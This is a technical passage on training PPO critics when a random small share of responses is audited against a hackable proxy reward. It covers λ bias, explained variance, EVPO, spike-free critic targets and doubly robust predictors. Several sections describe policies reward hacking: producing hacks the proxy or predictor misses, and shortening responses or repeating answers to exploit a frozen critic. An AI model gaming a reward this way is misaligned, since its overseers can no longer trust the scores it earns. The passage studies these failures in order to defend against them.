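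None of these experiments used audited rewards, and each repair helps less with them. Pretraining removes the critic's initial errors, but it uses responses from the initial policy, which will not include hacks that the policy discovers later. Pretraining on the proxy reward would be worse, because it would teach the critic that any hack in the data is worth 1. Pretraining on audited rewards would again give the critic too few spikes to learn from.

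Using a separate λ for the critic stops it from learning its own predictions, which is reason enough to do it. But the critic then has to fit every reward spike at full size, and the separate λ does not fix the flat predictions that *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* describes. It also does not change the bias formula, because the policy's λ is still below 1.

That matters most when λ is lowest. Wang and colleagues kept the critic's λ at 1 and varied the policy's. When the policy's λ is 0, the advantage of every token but the last is the change in the critic's prediction, and they found that ordinary critics got the direction of such changes right only about half the time.

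Bootstrapping is also used when a response is cut off. The standard advice is to use the critic's prediction for the state where the attempt stopped. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) instead assigned a future value of zero when a system crash ended a language-model agent's attempt early, and the agents learned faster and succeeded more often. Audited rewards add another reason to be cautious about bootstrapping, because a hack that is cut off before anyone can judge it would be credited with the critic's prediction of 0.9.

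### The price of λ = 1

Setting λ = 1 for both networks removes the bias, and other results suggest that it can hurt less than it did in the VC-PPO experiments. In Wei and colleagues' simulated control tasks, λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of light bootstrapping (α = 1.5) at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) used λ = 1 throughout for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its ordinary critic was a better baseline than the group average on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, but a slightly worse one when the task was to predict the inputs and outputs of programs.

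Those rewards had no rare, large values. With audited rewards, λ = 1 gives every token in a caught hack, including the harmless ones, an advantage of about −50.

The noise scale used by Wei and colleagues is the batch size, in responses, at which noise and signal are equally large. It equals the variance of a single response's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. In the one-token version of the running example, with a baseline of 0.9, the noise scale is 0.0576/0.0081, or about 7, under a full audit. With 2% audits it is 4.03/0.0081, or about 497. The trainer therefore needs 70 times as many responses for an equally precise update but only 1.4 times as many audits, so at λ = 1 rare auditing mostly increases the amount of text to generate.

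## Measuring whether a critic helps

At λ = 1, a critic cannot bias the update, so its usefulness depends on whether its predictions remove more noise than a plain average of rewards would. The usual measure is explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

where G is the observed return and V is the critic's prediction. A critic that predicts every return exactly scores 1, and any constant prediction scores 0. A negative score means that subtracting the predictions adds variance. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that G − V is the advantage when λ = 1, so the score is the fraction by which the critic reduces the variance of the advantages.

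### Why the sign matters

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, work out when a critic is a better baseline than the batch mean. They write each return as the true value of the state plus sampling noise, and each prediction as the true value plus the critic's error. Let S be the variance of the true values across states (the state signal), C the variance of the critic's error, and N the average variance of the sampling noise. If the critic's error is independent of the noise, then

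Var(G) = S + N
Var(G − V) = C + N
EV = (S − C) / (S + N)

The batch mean is the same for every state, so the variance of its error is S. The critic is the better baseline exactly when C is less than S, or equivalently when explained variance is positive. Sampling noise appears only in the denominator of explained variance, so it moves it closer to zero without changing its sign.

The ideal baseline would be a weighted average of the critic and the batch mean, with a weight of C/(C + S) on the batch mean. Computing that weight requires the true values, but the sign of the explained variance shows whether it is above or below one half. At each step, EVPO (explained variance policy optimization) therefore uses the critic alone if the batch's explained variance is positive and the batch mean alone otherwise. In theory, the advantages then have variance N + min(C, S), which is never more than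 with either baseline alone.

This guarantee has two gaps. First, variance ignores constant offsets, so a critic that predicts −4 everywhere scores 0, the same as one that predicts 0.9 everywhere. In the running example, the mean squared advantage is 29.0 with the −4 critic and 4.99 with the 0.9 critic. Second, Pan and colleagues prove their result for the true explained variance, but the algorithm uses an estimate from one batch, and they acknowledge that they have no bounds on the estimate's error.

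### The EVPO experiments

Pan and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. Explained variance stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 of 500 steps. During that time the policy gradients were unusually large, and the success rate was low and unstable.

To test whether a bad critic causes such problems, they trained a model on a small FrozenLake grid until it converged, then continued for 150 steps with random noise added to each of the critic's predictions. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, while the average value of a state was about 0.5. Success fell as the noise increased, and collapsed completely at 10. By comparison, the audit noise in the running example has a standard deviation of 2.2.

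Two other experiments reduced the critic's early influence. In one, the batch mean replaced the critic's predictions for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and 25 on FrozenLake, while the critic kept training. In the other, the critic trained alone for 200 steps before the policy started to learn. Both changes made learning faster and steadier. The first is the cleaner test, because the second also gives the critic 200 extra batches of data.

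The main comparison added two tasks, WebShop and MATH. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model must buy a product that matches an instruction. MATH is a set of competition problems, and the experiments on it used a 7-billion-parameter model. StarPO-S is a PPO variant that filters out responses with little variation in reward. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | MATH |
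|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 33.2 |
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| StarPO-S | 45.5 | 35.9 | 17.8 | 37.1 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 38.5 |
| EVPO | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

EVPO came first on every task, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Each figure is a run's best validation score, measured on 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. On MATH, the lead over DAPO is about one problem in 32. On Sokoban, EVPO and PPO trained for 500 steps, while the other methods trained for 400.

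On three of the tasks, EVPO used the critic more often as training went on. On FrozenLake this trend reversed around step 80, when progress stalled. Pan and colleagues also tried switching at explained variances of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 instead of 0, and 0 worked best. With thresholds above 0, training began normally but later collapsed. Thresholds below 0 slowed early learning.

A high critic score doesn't guarantee a good policy. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), one PPO variant's critic had an explained variance above 0.95 late in each run, after the reward had collapsed.

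### The score under audit noise

Auditing 2% of responses adds 4.90 to N and nothing to S. The next table shows the highest score any critic could get in the two-class example.

| Position in the response | Full audit | 2% audit |
|---|---|---|
| Start, with the prompt class known | 0.071 | 0.0013 |
| After any hack is visible | 1 | 0.018 |

The score can rise during a response because the text reveals more about the outcome. *EasyPPO* (2026) applies the same variance split to the tokens of a response, so variance that counts as sampling noise at the prompt can count as state signal at later tokens. But the audit draw never appears in the text, so the noise it adds remains.

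Ordinary explained-variance thresholds therefore don't work for audited rewards. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use search and calculation tools, starts policy training only when the critic's explained variance on held-out data exceeds 0.45. With a 2% audit rate, even a perfect critic would never reach that threshold.

Even the sign is unreliable in a single batch. Suppose a batch of 512 has 256 responses from each prompt class, and the critic predicts 0.9 + a for the class with 2% hacks and 0.9 − a for the class with 18%. If D is the difference between the two classes' average rewards in the batch, then

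Var(G − V) = Var(G) + a² − aD

For positive a, the score is positive only if D is greater than a. Each spike lowers its class average by 50/256, or 0.195. So for any a between 0 and 0.195, the score is positive exactly when the 18% class has more spikes than the 2% class. The table shows how often each result occurs.

| Critic's predictions (2% class, 18% class) | True score | Positive | Negative | Undefined |
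|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.82 (perfect) | +0.0013 | 56.6% | 7.5% | 35.9% |
| 1.08 and 0.72 (exaggerated) | −0.0007 | 56.6% | 7.5% | 35.9% |
| 0.82 and 0.98 (reversed) | −0.0038 | 4.0% | 60.1% | 35.9% |

The perfect critic fails to get a positive score in 43% of batches. The exaggerated critic is worse than a constant, yet its score has the same sign as the perfect critic's in every batch. The sign does usually identify a critic that has the two classes reversed.

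The undefined scores come from batches without a spike, where every reward is 1 and the variance in the denominator is therefore zero. If the code adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, a critic that ignores hacks and always predicts 1 gets a perfect score of 1, while the correct critic gets an enormous negative score. The ordinary training loss is just as misleading in these batches, since it is 0 for the critic that ignores hacks and 0.0164 for the correct one.

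Smaller groups make the problem worse. EVPO's algorithm calculates the score separately for the responses to each prompt. With eight responses per prompt, 98.4% of groups have no spike. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, warns that calculating explained variance on each processor and averaging the results gives a biased figure. If 512 responses were split evenly across eight processors, each processor's share would have an 88% chance of containing no spike.

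Pooling many batches helps, as long as the trainer adds up squared errors and not the signs of the separate scores. In the two-class example, replacing the constant 0.9 with the perfect critic lowers the average squared error by 0.0064. The standard deviation of that improvement is 0.357 per response, so detecting it at two standard errors takes

4 × (0.357 / 0.0064)² ≈ 12,500 responses

That is about 24 batches and 250 audits. The result is an average over those batches, during which both the policy and the critic change.

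Venkatraman and colleagues use past batches in this way in TETHER, which mixes the critic's prediction with a leave-one-out average. They fit the mixing weight to minimise squared error, which also penalises constant offsets, and smooth the weight over time. They never apply a weight to the batch they fitted it to, because the baseline would then depend on the rewards it adjusts. EVPO uses the current batch's rewards to choose its baseline. The resulting bias is negligible in the two-class example if the critic is accurate, but it grows with the difference between the two baselines.

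### High scores against bootstrapped targets

Comparing the critic with bootstrapped targets can produce a much better score, but those targets contain the critic's own predictions. In the earlier hacking example, explained variance at the first tokens would be nearly 1 at λ = 0.95, even though the critic ranks the two paths in the wrong order.

Misleading scores like those Qi and colleagues reported had appeared earlier in work on simulated robots. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested critics on states not used in training. The critics' predictions closely matched their GAE-based targets but were off by about 50% from actual returns. Holding out data therefore doesn't prevent misleading scores if the targets still contain the critic's predictions.

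Ilyas and colleagues also fitted a near-exact value function to 5 million state-action pairs. It reduced gradient variance much more than the learned critic did. With the usual 2,000 pairs per update, the learned critic seemed to reduce variance only slightly compared with no baseline, yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. A small reduction in variance can evidently matter a lot over a whole run. The comparison doesn't show how much of that benefit a simple average would have provided.

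### Testing against true labels

The most direct test is to audit every response in a held-out sample and compare the critic's predictions with the judge's verdicts, without dividing by p. The average verdict equals the average audited reward, so the critic should still predict the same values, but the audit noise is gone. In the two-class example, the standard deviation of the perfect critic's improvement falls from 0.357 to 0.046, and about 210 audits are enough to detect the improvement. The pooled training data has only slightly more audits, 250, but they are spread over 12,500 responses. Because the held-out test needs only 210 responses, the trainer can test one version of the critic on one version of the policy.

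Each such test would cost about 1,250 dollars at the earlier estimate of at least 6 dollars per audit. The training run described earlier, with 1,000 steps and a 2% audit rate, includes 10,240 audits, so one test would use about 2% of that budget. Testing late in the response takes fewer audits. If the critic perfectly recognises a hack once it is visible, about 28 audits would show that it beats a constant, though they would include only about three hacks.

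The training audits can also serve as a test, without any extra audits. The trainer has to save the critic's predictions for each audited response before training on it, then score them against the verdict. At about ten audits per batch, collecting 210 takes about 20 batches. If the audit rate varies, the trainer has to weight each result by one over its audit probability. The disadvantage, again, is that the policy and the critic change during those batches.

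A critic could do well on this test and still miss where in a response the value changes. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* splits squared error into the error in the average prediction for each response and the error in how predictions change within the response. Measuring the second part requires sampling repeated continuations from intermediate states. The trusted judge must score them, because the proxy would give every continuation in the running example a 1.

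That makes precise reference values very expensive. Estimating one state's value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 138 audited continuations if the true value is 0.9. A mathematics checker is practically free, but at 6 dollars each, the 155,000 or more continuations in the value-flattening study would have cost over 900,000 dollars. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) used only eight continuations from each partial solution to test a model that predicts success at each step. With eight continuations, the estimate for a state with a true value of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.11, which is too imprecise for one state but can be useful across many.

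Two continuations per state are enough to estimate the critic's average squared error. If their true rewards are r₁ and r₂, then

E[ (r₁ − V)(r₂ − V) | s ] = (true value − V)²

because the two continuations are independent and their noise averages out. With 100 states worth about 0.9 each, this takes 200 audits and gives a standard error of about 0.009 for an accurate critic. It would reveal a typical prediction error of about 0.13 or more, but not smaller ones.

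### Calibration and spikes

The trainer can also use a held-out sample to check calibration, meaning whether states that the critic values at 0.8, for example, earn 0.8 on average. The trainer groups states by predicted value and compares each group's average prediction with its average verdict. *Knowing When to Ask* did this for critics prepared in three ways. The average gap was 0.043 after pretraining on a carefully chosen mixture of examples, 0.137 after pretraining on random data, and 0.238 without pretraining. The critic pretrained on random data met the paper's minimum for ranking questions, but its predictions were too close to the average.

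When the true value is near 0.9, measuring a group's average to within 0.1 takes about 35 audits, so ten groups need 350. Because the critic makes its predictions before the audits, the trainer can audit the same number from each group, including rare groups with low predictions. Even a perfectly calibrated critic would show an average gap of about 0.04 in such a sample, so a gap that small is not evidence of miscalibration. A critic that predicts 0.9 everywhere is also well calibrated but can't tell states apart, so squared error has to be tested as well.

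These tests show how the critic reacts to a spike only if the trainer runs them immediately before and after each update that contains one. To do this, the trainer can keep the last 200 or so audited responses that the critic has not trained on and rerun the critic on them each time. This takes no new audits, because the verdicts are already known. The trainer needs to replace the sample regularly as the policy changes.

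In the two-class example, one spike among a prompt's eight responses should lower that prompt's prediction by about 0.06 and barely change predictions for unrelated prompts. If the average prediction over the whole sample falls by 0.5, the spike has changed the critic too much, even though a uniform drop would not affect explained variance. Repeating the measurement after each later batch shows how long recovery takes. At one spike per batch, the drops may overlap, so the clearest measurements come from spikes followed by several batches without a spike.

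## Removing the spikes from the critic's targets

PPO normally trains the policy and the critic on the same reward, but a trainer can change the critic's targets without changing the policy's reward. The policy update needs the scaled-up corrections, while the critic only needs targets whose average in each state is the true value. Several kinds of target meet that requirement without spikes. At λ = 1, the baseline lemma guarantees that changing the critic's targets adds no bias to the policy gradient.

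A fair comparison must count every response the policy writes, audited or not. The figures below therefore give the variance per response, which is the variance of the estimated average reward multiplied by the total number of responses. In the running example, with a critic trained on the scaled reward, the variance per response is 4.99 with a proxy and 44.2 without one.

### Training on audited responses only

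The simplest change is to compute the critic's loss only on audited responses, using the judge's verdict as the target without dividing by p. A typical batch of 512 then gives the critic nine targets of 1 and one of 0, instead of 511 targets of 1 and one of −49.

The average is still right. With Z marking an audit as before, the expected loss for a prediction v in state s is

E[ Z (true − v)² | s ] = p × E[ (true − v)² | s ]

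because the audit draw is independent of the response. The factor p makes the loss smaller but doesn't move its minimum, so the best prediction is E[true | s]. This is the true value, and also the average of the scaled reward.

A single verdict has a variance of 0.09, and one response in fifty gets a verdict, so the variance per response is 0.09/0.02 = 4.5, hardly better than the 4.99 for scaled rewards. For a critic that consists of a single number, switching from scaled rewards to verdicts makes almost no difference. A step size of 0.0002 on scaled rewards and a step size of 0.01 on verdicts both average over about 5,000 responses, and both lower the prediction by about 0.01 for each hack found.

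The change matters more for a network. As long as the predictions stay between 0 and 1, no error is larger than 1, so a single response can't dominate a batch. The targets late in a response also become consistent. For fifty responses that are visibly hacks, the scaled reward gives the critic 49 targets of 1 and one of −49, a variance of 49 around the correct value of 0. Verdicts give it one target of 0 and no targets for the other 49 responses, so the variance is zero.

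If the audit probability depends on the finished response, the critic's loss needs weights. Suppose again that the trainer audits 10% of hacks and 1% of honest responses. Hacks then make up 53% of the audited responses, and an unweighted critic would predict 0.47 at the start of a response instead of 0.9. Dividing each squared error by the audit probability p(y) of that response y corrects this:

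E[ (Z/p(y)) (true − v)² | s ] = E[ (true − v)² | s ]

The weights multiply the errors, not the targets, so the best prediction stays between 0 and 1. But an honest response now counts ten times as much as a hack in the loss, and very uneven audit rates would let a few responses dominate it again. If the audit probability depends only on the prompt, the trainer can omit the weights.

Weighting can't correct for failed audits when failure is correlated with the verdict. If the judge times out on half of the hacks and on no honest responses, the critic predicts 0.95. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) notes that established weighting methods assume rewards are missing at random, and develops a method for cases where the chance of a missing reward depends on the reward itself. In training, the simplest precaution is to rerun failed audits until the judge gives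 a verdict.

Training the critic only on audited responses doesn't solve the shortage of data. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic on mathematics with a correct-or-incorrect label for every response. Its average prediction started at −5.5 and took about 20 steps of 512 responses to reach the average reward. Those steps used 10,240 labels, the same as the number of audits in the 1,000-step run described earlier. After 51,200 labels, the critic ranked a correct response above an incorrect one to the same problem 77% of the time, and after 563,200 it did so 84% of the time. They updated the critic only once per batch, so several passes over the same labels might have taught it more. Still, a critic trained on only 10,240 labels would probably not learn much about individual problems.

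### Splitting the critic in two

Audited-only training also discards the proxy rewards. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025) makes the same objection to policy-gradient methods that use only the data with observed rewards. A split critic keeps the proxy rewards by writing the value as a sum:

V(s) = E[ proxy | s ] + E[ true − proxy | s ]

The trainer fits one output to the proxy reward on all responses and another to the unscaled correction on audited responses. With 0/1 rewards, the targets are 0 or 1 for the first output and between −1 and 1 for the second. If the audit probability depends on the response, fitting the second output requires the same weights as before.

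In the running example the variance per response is again 4.5, because the proxy gives every response a 1 and so has nothing to add. The split pays off when the proxy can recognise some failures. Suppose that 40% of responses are honest failures, which the proxy correctly rejects, 54% are correct and 6% are hacks. The variance per response is then

| Critic's target | Variance per response |
|---|---|
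| Scaled reward, with proxy | 3.19 |
| Verdicts on audited responses | 12.42 |
| Split critic | 3.01 |

Here, audited-only training needs about four times as many audits as the split critic to reach the same precision. It is even worse than the scaled reward with its spikes, at least for estimating an average.

A poor proxy can make the split worse than using verdicts alone. To prevent this, prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few labels with many predictions, multiplies the proxy by a weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and that with a suitable weight its variance is never higher than with labels alone. In a split critic, the targets become the weighted proxy and the verdict minus the weighted proxy. The best weight in the last example is 0.9, the share of accepted responses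 that are honest, but it lowers the variance only from 3.01 to 2.89.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) tests a similar split for predicting rewards. It fits a baseline to observational logs and adds a correction fitted to experimental data. The combination was competitive in the paper's benchmarks but not always the best, so a better guarantee for large samples doesn't ensure a better fit to a small sample.

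### Learning to predict the verdict

Audited-only training and the split critic leave the policy's reward unchanged, so the policy still gets a −49 about once a batch. To reduce those spikes as well, the trainer has to improve the proxy. One way is to train a predictor m(x, y) that reads the prompt x and the finished response y and estimates the judge's verdict. It replaces the proxy in the original formula:

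reward = m(x, y) + (Z/p) × (true − m(x, y))

The residual is the difference between the verdict and the prediction. If its mean square is 0.02, the variance of the reward is 0.09 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.07.

A predictor of roughly that quality would flag one response in ten as a likely hack. Nine in ten flags would be correct, and it would miss one hack in ten. Suppose it assigns 0.1 to flagged responses and 0.99 to the rest, which are the correct averages for the two groups.

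| Response | Reward without audit | Reward with audit | Audits per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, not flagged | 0.99 | 1.49 | 9.1 |
| Hack, flagged | 0.1 | −4.9 | 0.9 |
| Honest, flagged | 0.1 | 45.1 | 0.1 |
| Hack, missed | 0.99 | −48.5 | 0.1 |

The largest spikes are about as large as before, but they occur about once every five batches instead of once per batch. Half of them are now positive, because an audit can also clear an honest response that the predictor had flagged. Most hacks get a low reward even without an audit. In the one-token example, −0.071 of the expected update of −0.09 comes from the predictor, and the rest comes from the residuals.

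The noise in the policy update falls with the residuals. Noise and signal were equally large at a batch size of about 497 responses with the original proxy, but with this predictor they are equal at about 60. At a 2% audit rate, a batch of 60 includes little more than one audit, whereas auditing every response took seven audits to reach the same point. The predictor needs fewer because it carries over what it learned from past audits.

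The next table compares the critic's targets in the running example. Its last column gives the variance of the reward that the policy receives.

| Critic's target | Variance at the start of a response | Variance once any hack is visible | Variance of the policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled reward, no proxy | 44.2 | 44.1 | 44.2 |
| Scaled reward, with proxy | 4.99 | 4.90 | 4.99 |
| Verdicts on audited responses | 4.5 | 0 | 4.99 |
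| Split critic | 4.5 | 0 | 4.99 |
| Learned predictor and scaled residual | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1.07 |

The trainer can combine the last two rows by fitting one part of the critic to the predictor's output on all responses and the other to the unscaled residuals on audited ones. The policy's reward then has a variance of 1.07, and the critic's targets have no spikes.

Another option is to drop unaudited responses from the policy update. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li et al.) includes a baseline that does this for unaudited groups. In the running example, this would amount to a full audit of about ten responses a batch. There would be no spikes, and slightly less noise than with the scaled reward, because the proxy in that example adds no information. With a useful proxy or predictor, dropping unaudited responses would waste most of the data.

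### Why a wrong predictor does no harm on average

The audited reward is correct on average with any proxy, so a bad predictor adds variance but no bias. If the policy finds a new kind of hack that the predictor rates at 1, audits of that hack will again cause spikes in the critic's targets until the predictor learns to recognise it.

The predictor can train on every audit since the start of the run, because the verdict on a finished response doesn't depend on the policy that wrote it. However, old responses may differ from the new ones the predictor has to score. Unlike the verdicts, the critic's targets go out of date as the policy changes, because the value of a half-finished response depends on how the current policy would finish it.

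The formula also gives some protection against mistakes in the audit rate. If the trainer divides by p but the real audit probability is q, the average error in a response's reward is

(q/p − 1) × (true − m)

The error is zero if either the audit rate or the prediction is right, a property statisticians call double robustness. Suppose that half of the audits fail at random and the trainer still divides by 0.02. A hack's average reward should be 0, but it is 0.5 with the original proxy and 0.09 with the predictor in the example.

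### Fitting the predictor on other audits

The argument for unbiasedness assumes that the predictor m is fixed before the audit draw. This assumption fails if the trainer fits m to a response's verdict and then uses it to compute that same response's residual. In the extreme case, m memorises the audited verdicts and predicts 1 for everything else. Every residual is then zero, so an audited hack gets a reward of 0 and an unaudited one gets 1. The average reward for hacks is 0.98, and the expected update in the one-token example is −0.0018 instead of −0.09. The training log would still look excellent, with no spikes and a perfect fit to every audit.

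Cross-fitting prevents this. The trainer randomly divides the responses into groups. For each group, it fits a predictor on the audits from all the other groups and uses that predictor only on the group left out. This meets the condition that *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* sets for an unbiased estimate.

In reinforcement learning, it is easier to use a predictor fitted only to earlier batches. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* applies the same rule to continuous monitoring, choosing the predictor and the audit probabilities from past data before each new episode. The trainer can add the new audits to the predictor's training data after the policy update, so the predictor learns from them one batch late.

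The same caution applies to any weight that the trainer tunes. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the current batch to compute the weights for mixing trusted and predicted labels. They acknowledge that their variance formula therefore doesn't describe the update exactly, and that using the previous batch's weights would make it exact.

### What happens without the residual

Dropping the residual once a predictor is good, and using the prediction as the reward, removes the spikes completely and needs no further audits. But it also turns every mistake in the predictor into a fixed error in the reward. In the example, missed hacks get 0.99 instead of the 0 they average with the residual, while honest responses average 0.98 because the predictor sometimes flags them. A policy trained on the predictions alone would therefore do best by producing only the kind of hack that the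 predictor misses.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem for learned reward models in general, and notes that it gets worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. A predictor's average accuracy on old responses is therefore a poor guide to how much it will mislead a policy trained on it.

*Unlocking the Critic* tested this directly by freezing the trained critic described above and using its prediction at the end of each response as the only reward. The critic rated longer responses lower even among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, and the policy learned to exploit this. In a run with an earlier version of the critic, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. Meanwhile, the gap between the average predicted reward and the true accuracy grew from 0.19 to 0.70. Accuracy on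 validation problems fell by 17 points in 100 steps and by 32 in 230.

Correcting for length shifted the problem to repeated answers. In the continuous-score run with the strongest correction, accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from about 21% to 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of ordinary PPO with true labels, then fell to 16.2%. Responses became a third longer, and by the end a typical response stated its answer 68 times, up from about twice at the start.

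Training was stable when the researchers converted the corrected score to 0 or 1, so that pushing a score further above the threshold brought no extra reward. After 300 steps, one such run averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, against 41.8% for PPO with true labels. The starting policy already scored 40.0%, so the comparison could reveal little difference. The reward also became less accurate during training. At the start, the share of responses it accepted was at most one percentage point above the true success rate, but by step 300 it was about five points above. Thresholding evidently slows this kind of exploitation, but it can't correct the score's remaining errors.

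Replacing some predictions with true labels, without scaling up the residual, helps only in proportion to the number of labels. If the trainer does this for a random share p of the responses, the average reward is

(1 − p) × m + p × true

At p = 0.02, 98% of the predictor's error remains. In *Unlocking the Critic*, a run with half true labels ended with an excess acceptance rate of 1.3 points, much lower than the runs with no true labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) warns that adding a few human labels to many AI labels does not generally correct the bias and may reinforce it. Frankel and colleagues saw a related failure when they trained reward models on 5% human labels and 95% labels from another model. When that model agreed with humans only half the time, pooling all the labels gave 55% accuracy, compared with 66% for the human labels alone.

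### Origins and uses

Statisticians know the combination of a prediction and a scaled residual as augmented inverse-probability weighting. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* traces it to work by Robins and colleagues in 1994 and Hahn in 1998. It is the difference estimator from survey sampling, with a fitted model as the proxy. If the predictor converges to the correct average verdict, this estimator has the lowest large-sample variance of any well-behaved estimator that has the same audit probabilities and makes no further assumptions about the data.

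Frankel and colleagues show that the basic version of prediction-powered inference differs from the doubly robust loss only in the weight on the predictions. With n labelled and N unlabelled examples, that weight is 1 in basic prediction-powered inference and N/(N + n) in the doubly robust loss. At a 2% audit rate, the second weight is 0.98, so the two are almost the same.

An early use in reinforcement learning came from medicine. In *Semi-Supervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning and Value Estimation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues (2023) wanted to learn treatment rules from patient records. The real outcome often had to be extracted from clinical notes, which was too laborious to do for every patient, so they combined a small set of patients with known outcomes and a large set with only indirect indicators. Their method estimates the value of each treatment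 at each stage, much as a critic would. They prove that it is at least as efficient as using the labelled patients alone, and that a wrong model of the missing outcomes doesn't bias it.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to learning from human comparisons of two responses. They first train a flexible model of human preferences. When they fit the simpler reward model, they subtract the flexible model's expected loss on the labelled pairs and add back its expected loss on newly generated pairs. The two terms cancel on average, but they reduce the variance if the flexible model is accurate. On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, evaluators preferred the resulting responses to the baselines' responses 77% to 81% of the time. In theory, the advantage disappears in large samples if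 the simpler reward model is correct.

*DeDPO* (2026) uses a similar correction to train image generators on cheap synthetic preference labels, and reports results that match or exceed those from training on human labels alone. In both cases the preference data come from a fixed set of responses, so neither case tests a policy that can search for the predictor's mistakes.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* tested the estimator more directly by comparing four agents in a partly simulated benchmark, where an AI judge's accuracy depended on what an agent had done. The usual correction measures the judge's error rates once and applies them to every agent. Its estimate of one agent's success rate was off by 24.5 percentage points on average, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Random audits combined with predictions kept the average error for every agent below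 0.3 percentage points. A policy in training is like a series of different agents, so a correction measured at the start of a run could fail in the same way.

### Accepting some bias

Even a good predictor leaves noise that more unaudited responses can't remove. Frankel and colleagues prove that the variance of their unbiased estimators can't fall below S/n, where n is the number of trusted labels and S is the variance that the predictions fail to explain. They therefore apply only a fraction a of the correction. If B is the error of the predictions alone, the fraction that minimises the mean squared error, given plentiful predictions, is

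a = B² / (B² + S/n)

In the running example, the original proxy overestimates the average reward by B = 0.1, S is 0.09, and a batch has about ten audits, so the formula gives a = 0.53. For a single batch, this partial correction has a mean squared error of 0.0047, compared with 0.009 for the full correction. But the noise averages out over a run, while the bias left by the partial correction remains. Over ten batches, the error of the full correction falls to 0.0009, while that of the partial one only falls to 0.0025.

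Accepting bias helped in Frankel and colleagues' GRPO experiment. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with exact answer checks for 5% to 30% of the prompts and a noisier learned reward for the rest. With their method, the model solved 72.1% of test problems with the fewest checks and 75.2% with the most, 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than with an unbiased version. Their formula recalculates *a* at every step, so it should apply more of the correction if the policy begins to exploit the learned reward. However, it can adjust only for exploitation that the audits have already found, and if they found one hack per batch, its estimate of *B* would be very noisy.

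## Output range, loss function and inputs of the critic

In the running example, the true value of any state lies between 0 and 1, but an ordinary critic can predict −4 because its last layer is linear and can output any number. Better targets make such predictions less likely. The trainer can also change the critic's output range, loss function and inputs.

### Best Practice Critic Optimization

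Qi and colleagues developed their recipe, BPCO, one change at a time on the 1,460 mathematics problems mentioned earlier. The starting model could already solve all of them, so a sound method should reach nearly 100% reward. If a method falls short, the cause is an optimisation problem rather than a lack of model ability or data.

With ordinary PPO, reward rose and then collapsed even at λ = 1. DPPO, which replaces PPO's clip on the probability ratio with a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability, was stable at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0.99, where the critic's errors bias the update. Qi and colleagues therefore kept λ = 0.99 as a stress test for the critic.

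The critic turned out to be predicting values well outside the reward range of 0 to 1. The remedy was to pass the last layer's output z through a scaled arctangent:

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

Every finite z now gives a prediction within the range, and with this change the training reward approached 1. The next step was to train the critic on the final reward alone, which also ended the misleadingly high explained variance described earlier.

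Qi and colleagues also stopped normalising the advantages. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's mean advantage and divide by its standard deviation. As a policy approaches the optimum, its advantages should shrink towards zero. The remaining advantages are mostly noise, which the division scales back up. Without normalisation, the training reward was about the same and accuracy on new problems was higher. The last component of their method was a length-adaptive λ.

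Larger tests compared BPCO with two baselines. The critic-based baseline differed from BPCO only in leaving the critic's output unbounded and normalising the advantages. The critic-free baseline sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of BPCO's one, with the same total number of responses. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40,300 problems, BPCO beat both baselines. Removing the bound slowed learning and lowered accuracy on new problems, while normalising the advantages did only modest harm. With two 30-billion-parameter models, BPCO beat the critic-based baseline, which stopped improving after about 100 steps on one of them. BPCO beat the critic-free baseline on one model and roughly matched it on the other. These comparisons don't count the computation and memory that the critic needs.

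A linear output can also work if the critic learns fast enough. *T1* reports that, with a 27-billion-parameter model, the critic's explained variance was −39 when its learning rate was ten times the policy's and +0.11 when it was twenty times the policy's.

### Where the bound belongs under audits

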